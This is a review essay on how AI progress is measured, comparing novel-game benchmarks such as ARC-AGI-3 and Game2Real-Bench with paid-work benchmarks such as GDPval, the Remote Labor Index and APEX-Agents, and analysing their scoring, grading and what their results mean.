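An earlier proposal, *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025), argued that in a novel game the rules, the properties of objects or the goal should be hidden or should change during play. A new level or colour scheme is not enough. The player then has to form a theory of how the game works, choose actions that test it, and revise it. The paper recommends measuring how efficiently a system does this, because a final score can hide a long and wasteful search.

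François Chollet, who co-authored that proposal, created the ARC-AGI tests, and the 2026 edition works in much the same way. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the player small visual games without instructions, and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. According to *Schema* (2026), the test has 25 public games with 183 levels, and two further sets of 55 games that the organisers keep back.

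The score compares the number of actions the system took with a baseline from people playing for the first time:

level score = (human actions / system's actions)²

If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores 25%. It can score at most 115% on a level, and it scores zero on a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more. In a game of three levels with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a system that scores 100% on the first level and 25% on the second but fails the third gets (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 6 = 25%.

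The Conversation reported results from May 2026 in which AI systems scored under 1% and people scored 100%. The human score follows partly from the formula, which gives 100% to anyone who matches the baseline on every level. The AI score is harder to interpret because a system that finished every level would still score only 1% if it took ten times as many actions as a person. A score near zero can therefore mean either that the system failed or that it succeeded inefficiently. The ARC Prize Foundation has since tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, as Luo and colleagues note, so the May result no longer describes the leading models.

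In general game playing, a line of research much older than language models, a program receives the rules of a new game and has to play it. *Learning to Play* describes this as more general than AlphaZero, whose designers shaped its inputs and outputs by hand for each game. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models formal rules and asked them to list the legal moves or work out the position one or more steps later. A model could do this perfectly and still choose bad moves, so the exercise tests understanding of the rules separately from strategy. *Games of Knightian Uncertainty as AGI testbeds* (2024) argues that general game playing is no longer a useful test of general intelligence, and proposes games whose rules change suddenly.

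In Zork, a 1977 adventure game, the computer describes a place in words and the player types commands with no time limit, so the game requires neither sight nor speed. *Playing With AI* (2026) chose it because players need language, common sense about objects and the ability to test guesses about how the game works. Language models are well suited to reading, so poor vision cannot explain all their trouble with such games. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that models could play some text games well but struggled when a game required long-term planning or keeping track of where things are, and Zork requires both.

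GameWorld, another 2026 benchmark, deals with the ambiguity of low scores by reporting both the share of tasks a system completes and how far it gets on average. *VISTA* (2026) also uses these two measures. A system that gets halfway through every task has a success rate of zero and progress of 50%.

### How the surrounding software changes a score

A language model only produces text, so testers need software, usually called a harness, to connect it to a game. The harness controls what information the model receives, how long it can reason, what it can look up from earlier turns and how its text becomes a move. Two teams using different harnesses can get very different scores for the same model on the same game.

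The way the harness shows a game to the model can matter most. According to the slides for *Lmgame Bench*, a benchmark of six popular games, models often misread even simple boards in pictures, so the developers supplied a text table or a list of coordinates. *DiG-bench* (2026) made text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five without being told the rules, and people no longer had their usual advantage of needing fewer actions. The text games were not exact copies, because some of the original puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that much of that model's difficulty was in seeing the game rather than in discovering its rules.

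Better descriptions do not fix every failure. In Super Mario Bros, a model could describe a pipe and explain that Mario should jump over it, yet fail to time the jump, even though the harness paused the game until the model replied.

The record of earlier moves can also do harm. When a model tries an illegal move, a harness normally adds the move and an error message to the transcript and asks again. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which small models called software tools or repaired programs. Every instruction-tuned model tested became more likely to repeat a failed action after reading the record of its failure, mostly because the record contained the words of that action. The paper takes up the same question for Connect Four, Othello and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. This weakness is easy to see in games, but it also affects useful work such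 as repairing programs.

Some harnesses combine suggestions from several models. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 won 32.3% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. When the testers also collected suggestions from two copies of a smaller model and had a fourth model combine them, the win rate rose to 62.9%. The same arrangement raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's win rate from 41.9% to 78.9%.

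A harness may let a model play without choosing moves itself. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach and colleagues (2025) had a language model turn a game's rules into a program that works out the legal moves and their results. Tree search then used this program to look ahead, much as AlphaZero used the rules of chess. The method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games. A model that plays badly but codes well may therefore be able to write a program that plays well. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) examines this approach on ARC-AGI-3, where the agent has to infer the rules before it can write them down.

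Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, but AInauten's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* (2026) points out that it relied on custom software and took far longer than a person. Relying on this software matters little for judging usefulness, because an employer buys a model together with its software. But it raises Lighthill's old objection to treating such results as evidence of general ability, which is that people supplied the knowledge.

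*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness with separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning. Testers can switch each module on or off and report how much of a score depends on it.

### Whether game scores predict real ones

People who argue about whether games resemble life rarely offer measurements. *Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models (language models that also take in pictures) on 1,000 toy-game questions and 400 questions about the real world.

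They matched the two sets on four kinds of reasoning: noticing fine details, spatial reasoning, satisfying several constraints at once, and planning a sequence of steps. In one toy task, the model has to work out which face of a cube is on top after a series of rolls. The real questions use material such as photographs and videos, and some show furniture before and after a step in an IKEA assembly manual. The models had no tools, and a program checked the answers to the game questions.

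Models that did well on the games generally did well on the real questions. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.935, where 1 would mean they lay exactly on a rising straight line. A straight line based on the game scores therefore accounts for about 87% (0.935 squared) of the variation in scores on the real questions. The correlation between the two rankings was also 0.935.

The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to the best commercial systems of mid-2026, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. The picture is less tidy near the top. These averages follow from the scores that Liu and colleagues give for each group of tasks:

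| Model | Toy games | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 58% |
| Gemma4-31B | 35% | 48% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8% | 24% |

The model that scores lowest on the games is also the weakest on the real questions, but the game scores would be a poor guide for choosing among the top four. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Gemini by 15 points on the games but has no lead on the real questions, where a two-point difference could easily be chance. Qwen3.8-27B scores lower than Claude on the games but higher on the real questions.

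Liu and colleagues caution that the correlation does not show that models reason in the same way in both settings. Part of it also has a simpler explanation, since both halves of the test consist of questions about pictures, and models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. To show that games are especially informative, researchers would have to find that they predicted the real scores better than an ordinary test did, such as a set of school mathematics problems.

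The relationship may hold only among models built in similar ways, which would exclude a chess machine such as Deep Blue. It may also not hold between tasks that differ more than these do. For example, answering a question about an assembly manual is very different from assembling the furniture or satisfying the customer who ordered it.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.3% on the whole benchmark without extended reasoning and 69.8% with it. Anyone who used the first score to predict how well the model would perform at work with reasoning switched on would badly underestimate it.

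### Whether practice at games improves real performance

A model's score on a game can predict its performance on real tasks even if practising the game would not improve that performance. A vocabulary test, for example, may show fairly well which pupils understand difficult books, but memorising its words would do little for their reading. Liu and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which they showed four models one solved game example before each real question.

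The example was chosen at random from a pool of 168, so it often came from a different kind of task. It included the picture, the question and the final answer, but no explanation. The four models' scores fell by an average of 1.34 percentage points.

The average combines opposite effects. Scores on questions about constraints rose by 4.89 points, and Qwen3.5-9B went from 24.3% to 39.9%. Scores on noticing fine details fell by 4.92 points, and all four models did worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that an example of rule-following may help a model organise a problem with many constraints, while an unrelated picture only distracts it from details. Only Qwen3.5-9B improved overall, by 1.49 points.

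This is a weak test of practice, because a single example leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training on games has given better results. *Play to Generalize* used reinforcement learning to train a fairly small model on simple arcade games such as Snake. The model's scores then rose on tests of mathematics with pictures and on questions from many academic subjects, although the training had included no equations or worked solutions. It also beat models trained specifically for such questions. *lmgame-Bench* likewise reports that training on Sokoban and Tetris improved performance on various other tasks.

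These experiments are the most direct evidence from this period that playing games can make a model better at other tasks, because the same model that learned the games was tested on those tasks. With AlphaGo, only the method was reused for other problems. The improvements in these experiments, however, were only on other benchmarks, and the training may have taught general habits, such as looking carefully at a picture before answering, that other exercises could also teach.

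Training on games can also spoil them as tests. If developers train a model on a benchmark's games, its score may rise much faster than its other abilities and no longer correlate with them as it did before. Ying and colleagues keep 90% of the AI GameStore's games private for this reason and plan to keep adding new ones.

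## Tests built from paid work (2025–2026)

In 2025 researchers began building benchmarks from jobs that employers and clients already paid for, such as redrawing a floor plan or preparing a stage layout for a touring band. GPT-5.5 scored very differently on the two best known of these tests. OpenAI reported that the model, which it developed, did at least as well as a professional on 84.9% of the tasks in GDPval, which are mostly office work. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%.

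### The case for economic stakes

Payment shows that somebody outside AI research wanted the result. A client who pays $200 for a floor plan has a use for it, while a chess program can succeed completely without producing anything an employer would buy.

The buyer also decides what counts as success. Researchers who write their own scoring rule may reward whatever is easy to score, but a client can reject a drawing that follows every written instruction and still looks amateurish. Because a person has already done the job, researchers know roughly what it costs without AI and can compare AI against that cost. Lighthill made a similar comparison in 1973, when he judged AI against conventional engineering.

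Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who built a test called Agents' Last Exam, complain that "benchmark victories have accumulated faster than measurable transformation in core industries". Their examples of these victories include beating world champions at games. They also argue that progress tends to speed up in any field that has a widely used automatic test, so they want such tests for finance, law and manufacturing.

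Other test designers wanted earlier or clearer evidence of AI's effects on jobs. OpenAI's researchers point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, so the effects of AI will appear late in figures on adoption and growth. Scale AI, a data company that built the Remote Labor Index with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, chose freelance work because each project comes with a brief, a price and a finished product. OpenAI and Scale AI also have a commercial interest, since OpenAI sells AI models and Scale AI sells training data to AI developers.

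The people who originally did the work faced real stakes, but when an AI system repeats a project for a test, no client is waiting for it and a bad floor plan has no consequences. Researchers need a person or program to judge the result as the client would, so these tests depend heavily on their graders.

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, from February 2025, avoided much of this difficulty by using only software jobs, which are unusually easy for a computer to check. It has 1,488 tasks from the freelance site Upwork, for which a company had paid a total of $1 million. In some tasks, the model fixes a fault or adds a feature, and automatic tests written by engineers check the result by operating the software as a user would. In others, the model chooses among freelancers' proposals, and the right answer is the one the company's manager chose. Of the models first tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing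 jobs worth about $400,000.

### How GDPval works

GDPval covers many more occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, started with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on computers. The resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. A task goes through these steps:

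1. A professional writes a request based on real work, attaches any files it needs and supplies a finished product. These authors had an average of 14 years of experience.
2. Reviewers check the task at least three times, and the author revises it.
3. A model receives the same request and files and produces its own version.
4. Another professional in the same occupation compares the versions without being told who made them. One comparison takes more than an hour on average.

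The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and its scores come from this public set. A model's score is the share of comparisons in which the grader preferred the model's work or called a tie.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in September 2025, with 47.6%. Each model attempted every task three times, and three professionals graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Claude did best on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was better at calculating correctly and following instructions. The graders could sometimes guess which model had produced the work, because OpenAI's models used many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

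Some of the faults were superficial. More than half of GPT-5's PDF files contained stray black squares, which disappeared when the researchers told the model to check images of its pages. The new instructions also raised its win rate by five percentage points.

Scores rose quickly after that. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI designed the test and reported all three scores.

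Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional could save by trying a model first and redoing the work if the result was poor. With one attempt, the expected time is

expected hours = hours to review + (1 − success rate) × hours to do the task

GDPval tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. If the professional instead spends one hour reviewing a model's output and redoes the task when the model fails, the expected time is 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours at a success rate of 47.6%, and 2.1 hours at 84.9%. This assumes that the professional notices every failure and that a win or tie means the output is good enough to use, although a grader may prefer the better of two poor documents.

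GDPval's task values are less directly tied to real payments than SWE-Lancer's. GDPval values each task by multiplying the estimated hours by the median wage, so nobody necessarily paid that amount for the work. It also gives the model everything it needs in the request, while a real employee often has to find out what the task is. In an experiment that removed some of this context, the model tested did worse.

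### The Artificial Analysis version

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks. Its scores measure something different from OpenAI's, because AI judges grade the work and don't compare it with work done by humans.

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test in which a judge model compares two models' files and picks the better set. The company draws each judge from a panel of three models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to reduce the risk that a judge favours its own maker's products. It converts the results into Elo ratings, on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600.

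In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The margins of error are about 26 points, so the order of these three could be due to chance. By the usual Elo formula, Claude should score about 82% against the DeepSeek model, which it leads by 266 points. These ratings don't measure how Claude would do against a professional.

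Ratings of this kind can also fall from one model to the next. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the previous version of the test. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and did better on some other business tests. It may have put less work into each document rather than being less capable.

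AI judges are much cheaper than professionals but often disagree with them. An automatic grader that OpenAI trained for GDPval agreed with human graders 66% of the time. Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, so no judge could match every professional's preferences.

### How the Remote Labor Index judges a project

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of their projects from freelancers on Upwork, as samples of past work. They kept 240 of 550 projects, in fields such as animation, architecture, audio, product design and data analysis. They excluded work that requires talking with the client, working in a team or waiting a long time to judge the result.

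Each project includes the brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few cost over $10,000. The 240 projects cost $143,991 in total. The researchers keep 230 of them private so that developers cannot train models on them.

Three evaluators compare the AI system's files with the professional's for each project, and the majority decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

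Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly every project fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The researchers also rechecked every AI product that had passed, which is a better safeguard.

In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many failures were crude, such as files that would not open, an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and pictures of a house that changed shape from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

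### Counting projects and counting money

The automation rate gives a $50 logo the same weight as a $5,000 building design. Mazeika and colleagues also added up what the professionals had charged for the projects that each system completed:

| System | Projects completed | Share of projects | Value of completed projects | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% |
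| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% |

Every system completed a smaller share of the projects by value than by number, because the ones it completed were cheaper than average. Manus's six completed projects were worth about $287 each on average, compared with about $600 for the whole set. GPT-5 completed fewer projects than Grok 4, but their total value was higher. With so few completed projects, a single expensive one can change the ranking by value.

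The researchers also calculate how much AI lowers the cost of the whole set of projects, which they call "autoflation". For each project, they take the cheapest acceptable option:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

Suppose a person charges $200 for each of three projects, and an AI system costs $20 to run on each but succeeds at only one. The lowest costs for acceptable work are $20, $200 and $200, so autoflation is 1 − 420/600 = 30%. But a client who tried the AI first on all three would also have paid $40 for the two failures. That reduces the saving to about 23%, and the cost of checking the results would reduce it further.

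### The rise to 15.8%

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that the best rate had risen from 2.5% to 16.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved that rate, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

Fable 5's 16.1% success rate came from an incomplete run. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had results for only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. The rate corresponds to about 35 successes. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been about 14.6%.

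The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives a success rate of 15.8%, which would match 38 successes across all 240 projects. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard showed the same figure in late July. These results do not include models released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2.

If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the margin of error on 15.8% would be about plus or minus 4.6 percentage points. The rise from 2.5% is much too large to be chance, but the difference between Manus and Grok 4 in 2025 was only one project.

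But the rise does not measure improvement in the models alone, because the researchers changed the conditions too:

| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software around the model | OpenHands or Scale AI's own computer-use software, apart from ready-made agents such as Manus | Claude Code or Codex, with a tool for operating graphical programs |
| Spending limit per project | $30 | $50, or $150 for Fable 5 |
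| Review before delivery | No separate critic | A second AI agent criticised the work and the first revised it |

In 2026 each system also had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. The choice of tools had already affected results in 2025, when GPT-5 completed four projects with one set and two with another. Running an older model under the 2026 conditions would show how much of the rise came from newer models rather than the new conditions.

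For a client, the combined result matters more than its causes. The spending limit matters too, because nobody knows in advance which projects will succeed, so the client pays for the failures as well. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 on each of the 240 projects, its 38 successes would have cost about $950 each, more than the average human price of $600. The true cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that most projects would not reach it.

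The new models' work was better but often still below a professional standard. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. The Center for AI Safety judged that no client would accept this ring or the other two Fable 5 products it displayed.

### Automatic graders that overrate new models

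Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the judge until its overall pass rate for four older models matched that of the human evaluators. They then tried it on two models it had not seen:

| Models | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, used to adjust the judge | 3.3% | about 3% |
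| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated GPT-5.5's rate by a factor of about 2.9 and Opus 4.8's by about 2.3. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so researchers could use it to track which systems are improving, but not to measure how many jobs they can do.

The researchers think the judge failed because inspecting such work takes the same skills as producing it. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was misshapen. A judge would miss this unless it opened the model in the right program and looked around, and AI systems are still weak at operating such programs.

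The judge's errors were small on the older models, whose failures were presumably easier to see, and grew when the work started to look professional. Weak opponents can similarly make a game-playing program look stronger than it is.

### APEX-Agents and Agents' Last Exam

Automatic grading works much better when the correct answer is known in advance. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) wrote 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law for *APEX-Agents*. Their company, Mercor, had teams of professionals act out 33 projects for five to ten days each, sending messages and producing spreadsheets and reports. The AI agent has to work with the files from these projects, about 166 per project.

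In one task, the agent must calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from a share price in one file and earnings in another. A professional lists what a correct answer must contain, usually about four points, and the agent passes only if it gets all of them right. An AI judge decides each point separately, which is much easier for a ratio than for a question such as whether a client would like a ring. In a check, the judge matched 98.5% of 747 human decisions.

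In January 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of tasks on a single attempt, and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%. The models were inconsistent from one attempt to the next. GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, but no model passed more than 13.4% of tasks all eight times. The task writers could test their tasks on leading models and revise them in response, which may have made the tasks harder for AI than ordinary work is.

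The models in that first ranking are now old, and newer scores are hard to compare with it. The public leaderboard uses the models' highest reasoning settings and the latest version of the tools. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) uses each model's default setting and different software, and warns against comparing its results with the leaderboard's. Artificial Analysis runs only 452 of the tasks.

Sun and colleagues wanted Agents' Last Exam to cover many more fields without human graders. More than 250 experts helped build it, mostly by contributing projects they had already completed. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including engineering, medicine and film production. Only 150 of the tasks are public, and 323 were still awaiting final checks.

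A program scores nearly every task. On many tasks, work that fails an initial check scores zero. For instance, instructions for a cutting machine get zero if the tool would crash into something. Otherwise, the program measures how closely the finished part would match the design.

The test can include only tasks that a program can score. Sun and colleagues would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because a program has nothing to compare the result with. They would accept a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular editor, since a program can play both versions and check that they behave alike. Much creative work is more like the RPG task. To test paid work automatically, researchers have to give it goals nearly as exact as those of a game.

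In the first results, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software did best, fully completing 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest group and none of the 38 in the hardest group, where no system passed more than one.

By November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* with 45.9%, followed by Kimi 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 43.4%. The top score is nearly double the best on the original version, but the new version may be easier, because it has 122 tasks, exactly as many as the original's two easier groups combined. If v1.1 leaves out the hardest group, the fair comparison is with GPT-5.5 with Codex's average score on those two groups, weighted by their size, which is about 31%.

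### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

GPT-5.5's scores of 84.9% and 6.3% answer similar questions, since both compare a model's work with a professional's. The tests differ in what they ask for and how they judge it:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical product | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, video, audio, drawings and web applications |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
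| Who judges | A professional in the same occupation, not told which work is human | Trained evaluators, with the human's work as the reference |
| What passes | Work that the grader likes at least as much as the human's | Work at least as good as the human's that a reasonable client would accept |

Vague instructions cannot explain much of the gap. Brand and Burnham (2026) review both tests and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and describe the tasks in all three as well defined and fairly self-contained.

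The greater size of the freelance projects is a more plausible explanation, because one bad part can ruin the whole, but it doesn't fit the Center for AI Safety's results. A model with an independent 85% chance of doing each part acceptably would complete a 17-part project only 6.3% of the time (0.85^17). If this were the cause, longer projects should fail more often, but success rates were flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person and still too hard for the models, while the models can do in minutes some programming that takes a person hours.

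The type of work probably matters most. Language models can write a report or build a spreadsheet almost entirely through text and code. To animate an advertisement or model a ring, they have to judge shapes, movement and sound, and notice when something looks wrong. Mazeika and colleagues included a lot of such work because earlier tests had concentrated on software, research and writing, where models were already stronger. The few projects that AI systems completed in 2025 included report writing and charts made with code.

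Differences in grading may widen the gap. GDPval's graders choose between unlabelled versions, so a model's work can beat a careless professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, evaluators treat the professional's work as the standard, which could make them stricter with the AI's version. The freelancers also chose which past projects to offer and may have picked their better ones. Researchers could measure the effect of grading by having the same professionals judge GPT-5.5's work on both sets of tasks under both rules.

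## Whether paid-work tests measure progress better

Critics of games as a measure of AI progress ask whether winning at chess shows anything beyond skill at chess. The same question applies to GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly office work. Its tasks look like work, but a model might do well on them through the same general ability that helps it pass a science exam, and still be unable to do a whole job.

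### Whether economic benchmarks measure anything distinct

Public leaderboards, which companies use to choose models, now list tests of paid work beside tests of academic knowledge. A paid-work score helps a buyer only if it gives information that the other scores don't. Zhu (2026) tested this in *One Capability or Many?*, using a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026.

Zhu compared 12 benchmarks. Four were "economic": Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, Terminal-Bench (computing tasks done by typing commands), the customer-service test τ²-Bench, and τ³-Banking from the same family. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and following instructions. The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, counting a model separately at each reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

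Zhu first used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. Suppose a school tests its pupils on vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and geometry. If pupils who are good at vocabulary are usually good at reading but no more likely than others to be good at arithmetic, the scores suggest two factors, one for language and one for mathematics. If pupils who do well on one test do well on all four, one factor is enough to explain the scores. A test's "loading" on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

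As with school pupils, AI models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. If each of the 12 benchmarks contributes one unit of variation, a single combined score accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, or 79%. The next best combined score accounted for only 0.91. Random numbers in a table of the same size can easily produce a second value as high as 1.57, so the rule Zhu had chosen in advance kept only the first score.

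That factor arises partly because newer models are better at almost everything. Release date alone accounted for about half of its variation. Zhu subtracted the part of each score that release date could predict and repeated the analysis, and one factor was again enough. By this test, the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to produce three factors, with an average loading of 0.72 on one of them, compared with 0.32 for the other benchmarks. But three was not the number of factors selected by the rule, so Zhu treats this grouping only as a hypothesis.

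In a second test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and estimated the models' scores on it from their scores on the other 11. The simplest estimate, which used the average of those 11 scores, explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and an estimate based on three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but too consistent to attribute to chance.

The two tests disagree mainly because factor analysis required a much larger effect. One combined score already accounted for 9.53 of the 12 units, leaving 2.47. A second factor would have needed 1.57 of those, or nearly two-thirds, while the prediction test required only a small, reliable improvement.

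The factor analysis tested whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own, while the prediction test checked whether a single average loses useful information. It does, but using the three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks slightly more than for the four economic ones, so the lost information is not specific to paid work. The improvement also depended on the statistical method. With methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the three factors made predictions worse.

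Zhu reasonably concludes that leaderboards should keep reporting the benchmarks separately, but the case for a distinct economic ability is still weak. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three were still among the predictors. Hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test. Zhu also did not compare scores with anyone's actual work. Game2Real-Bench left a similar gap for games, since both halves consisted of questions about pictures.

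### Self-contained tasks and whole jobs

In their review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham expect progress on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that even very high scores would not show that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained.

In all three tests, the AI system receives one set of instructions, works alone and submits its files, whereas a freelancer would normally ask questions, show a draft and revise it. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the information the task requires. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant and half-finished files, so its setup is closer to that of an office computer, but its tasks are still separate from a company's wider policies and plans.

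Brand and Burnham think that top scores would change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming. People would spend less time carrying out tasks and more planning, delegating and checking. Suppose a designer works 40 hours a week and spends 24 of them on tasks that could be handed over with a complete brief. The other 16 go on finding out what clients want and dealing with changes. If AI did the 24 hours of tasks perfectly and the designer needed four hours to check them, the same work would take the designer 20 hours. A firm could then need half as many designers, but the job would still exist.

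Paid-work tests also go out of date, while chess does not. About 5% of GDPval's tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened. Two of the public tasks relied on web pages that no longer opened when Brand and Burnham checked.

### What benchmarks leave out of organisations

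*Harder Than the Task* gives the example of a human resources employee who has to determine the official start dates of some staff after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the facts are spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees. Some sources conflict, some are confidential, and there is a deadline.

The paper calls this organisational difficulty, as opposed to the technical difficulty of a task whose goal, materials and permissions are all given. It divides organisational difficulty into six features and counts how many benchmarks include each. The "prominent" benchmarks in the table come from two public indices, leading conferences and AI companies' own reports. The comparison group is conference benchmarks about organisations or games.

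| Feature | Example | Prominent benchmarks (522) | Organisational and game-based benchmarks (523) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on other tasks | A report needs figures that another team is still preparing | 19 | 165 |
| Scattered or conflicting information | Two documents give different dates | 66 | 272 |
| Authority | A manager has to approve a purchase | 27 | 86 |
| Timing | A supplier must reply before work can start | 34 | 176 |
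| Incentives | Two departments want different outcomes | 44 | 194 |
| Changing conditions | The customer's needs change midway | 45 | 179 |
| At least one of these | | 118 (23%) | 402 (77%) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index include none of the six features. Benchmarks that include one tend to use a simple form of it. Authority is often a written policy that the AI has to follow, and only four of the 522 benchmarks have colleagues who hold knowledge the AI needs. Coverage is improving, though, as only one of the 49 prominent benchmarks published before 2023 included any of the six features, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026.

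The 77% figure combines games with tests about organisations, so it can't be read as a result for games alone. But the paper also reports that incentives and changing conditions are about as common in tests based only on games as in tests based only on organisations. In a game with several players, each has a reason to bargain with the others or mislead them, which is missing from a freelance brief on the Remote Labor Index. Games rarely include authority, because players seldom need anyone's permission to act.

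These counts may miss features that a benchmark's developers did not describe in their paper, because the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers and support every positive finding with a quotation. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, the company behind APEX-Agents, which could benefit from demand for new kinds of benchmark.

The counts also don't show how much each feature matters. τ²-Bench offers some evidence. It compared a model acting alone with one that had to guide a simulated customer through the same kind of task, and success dropped substantially with the customer involved. τ²-Bench also had the lowest loading of the economic benchmarks in Zhu's data on the factor they shared. Working with another person may therefore draw on something that the other tests miss, but one benchmark isn't enough to establish that.

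### Comparing scores with the freelance market

If AI systems can do work that clients accept, clients should eventually change whom they hire and what they pay. Upwork is a natural place to look for these changes, since both SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index took their projects from it.

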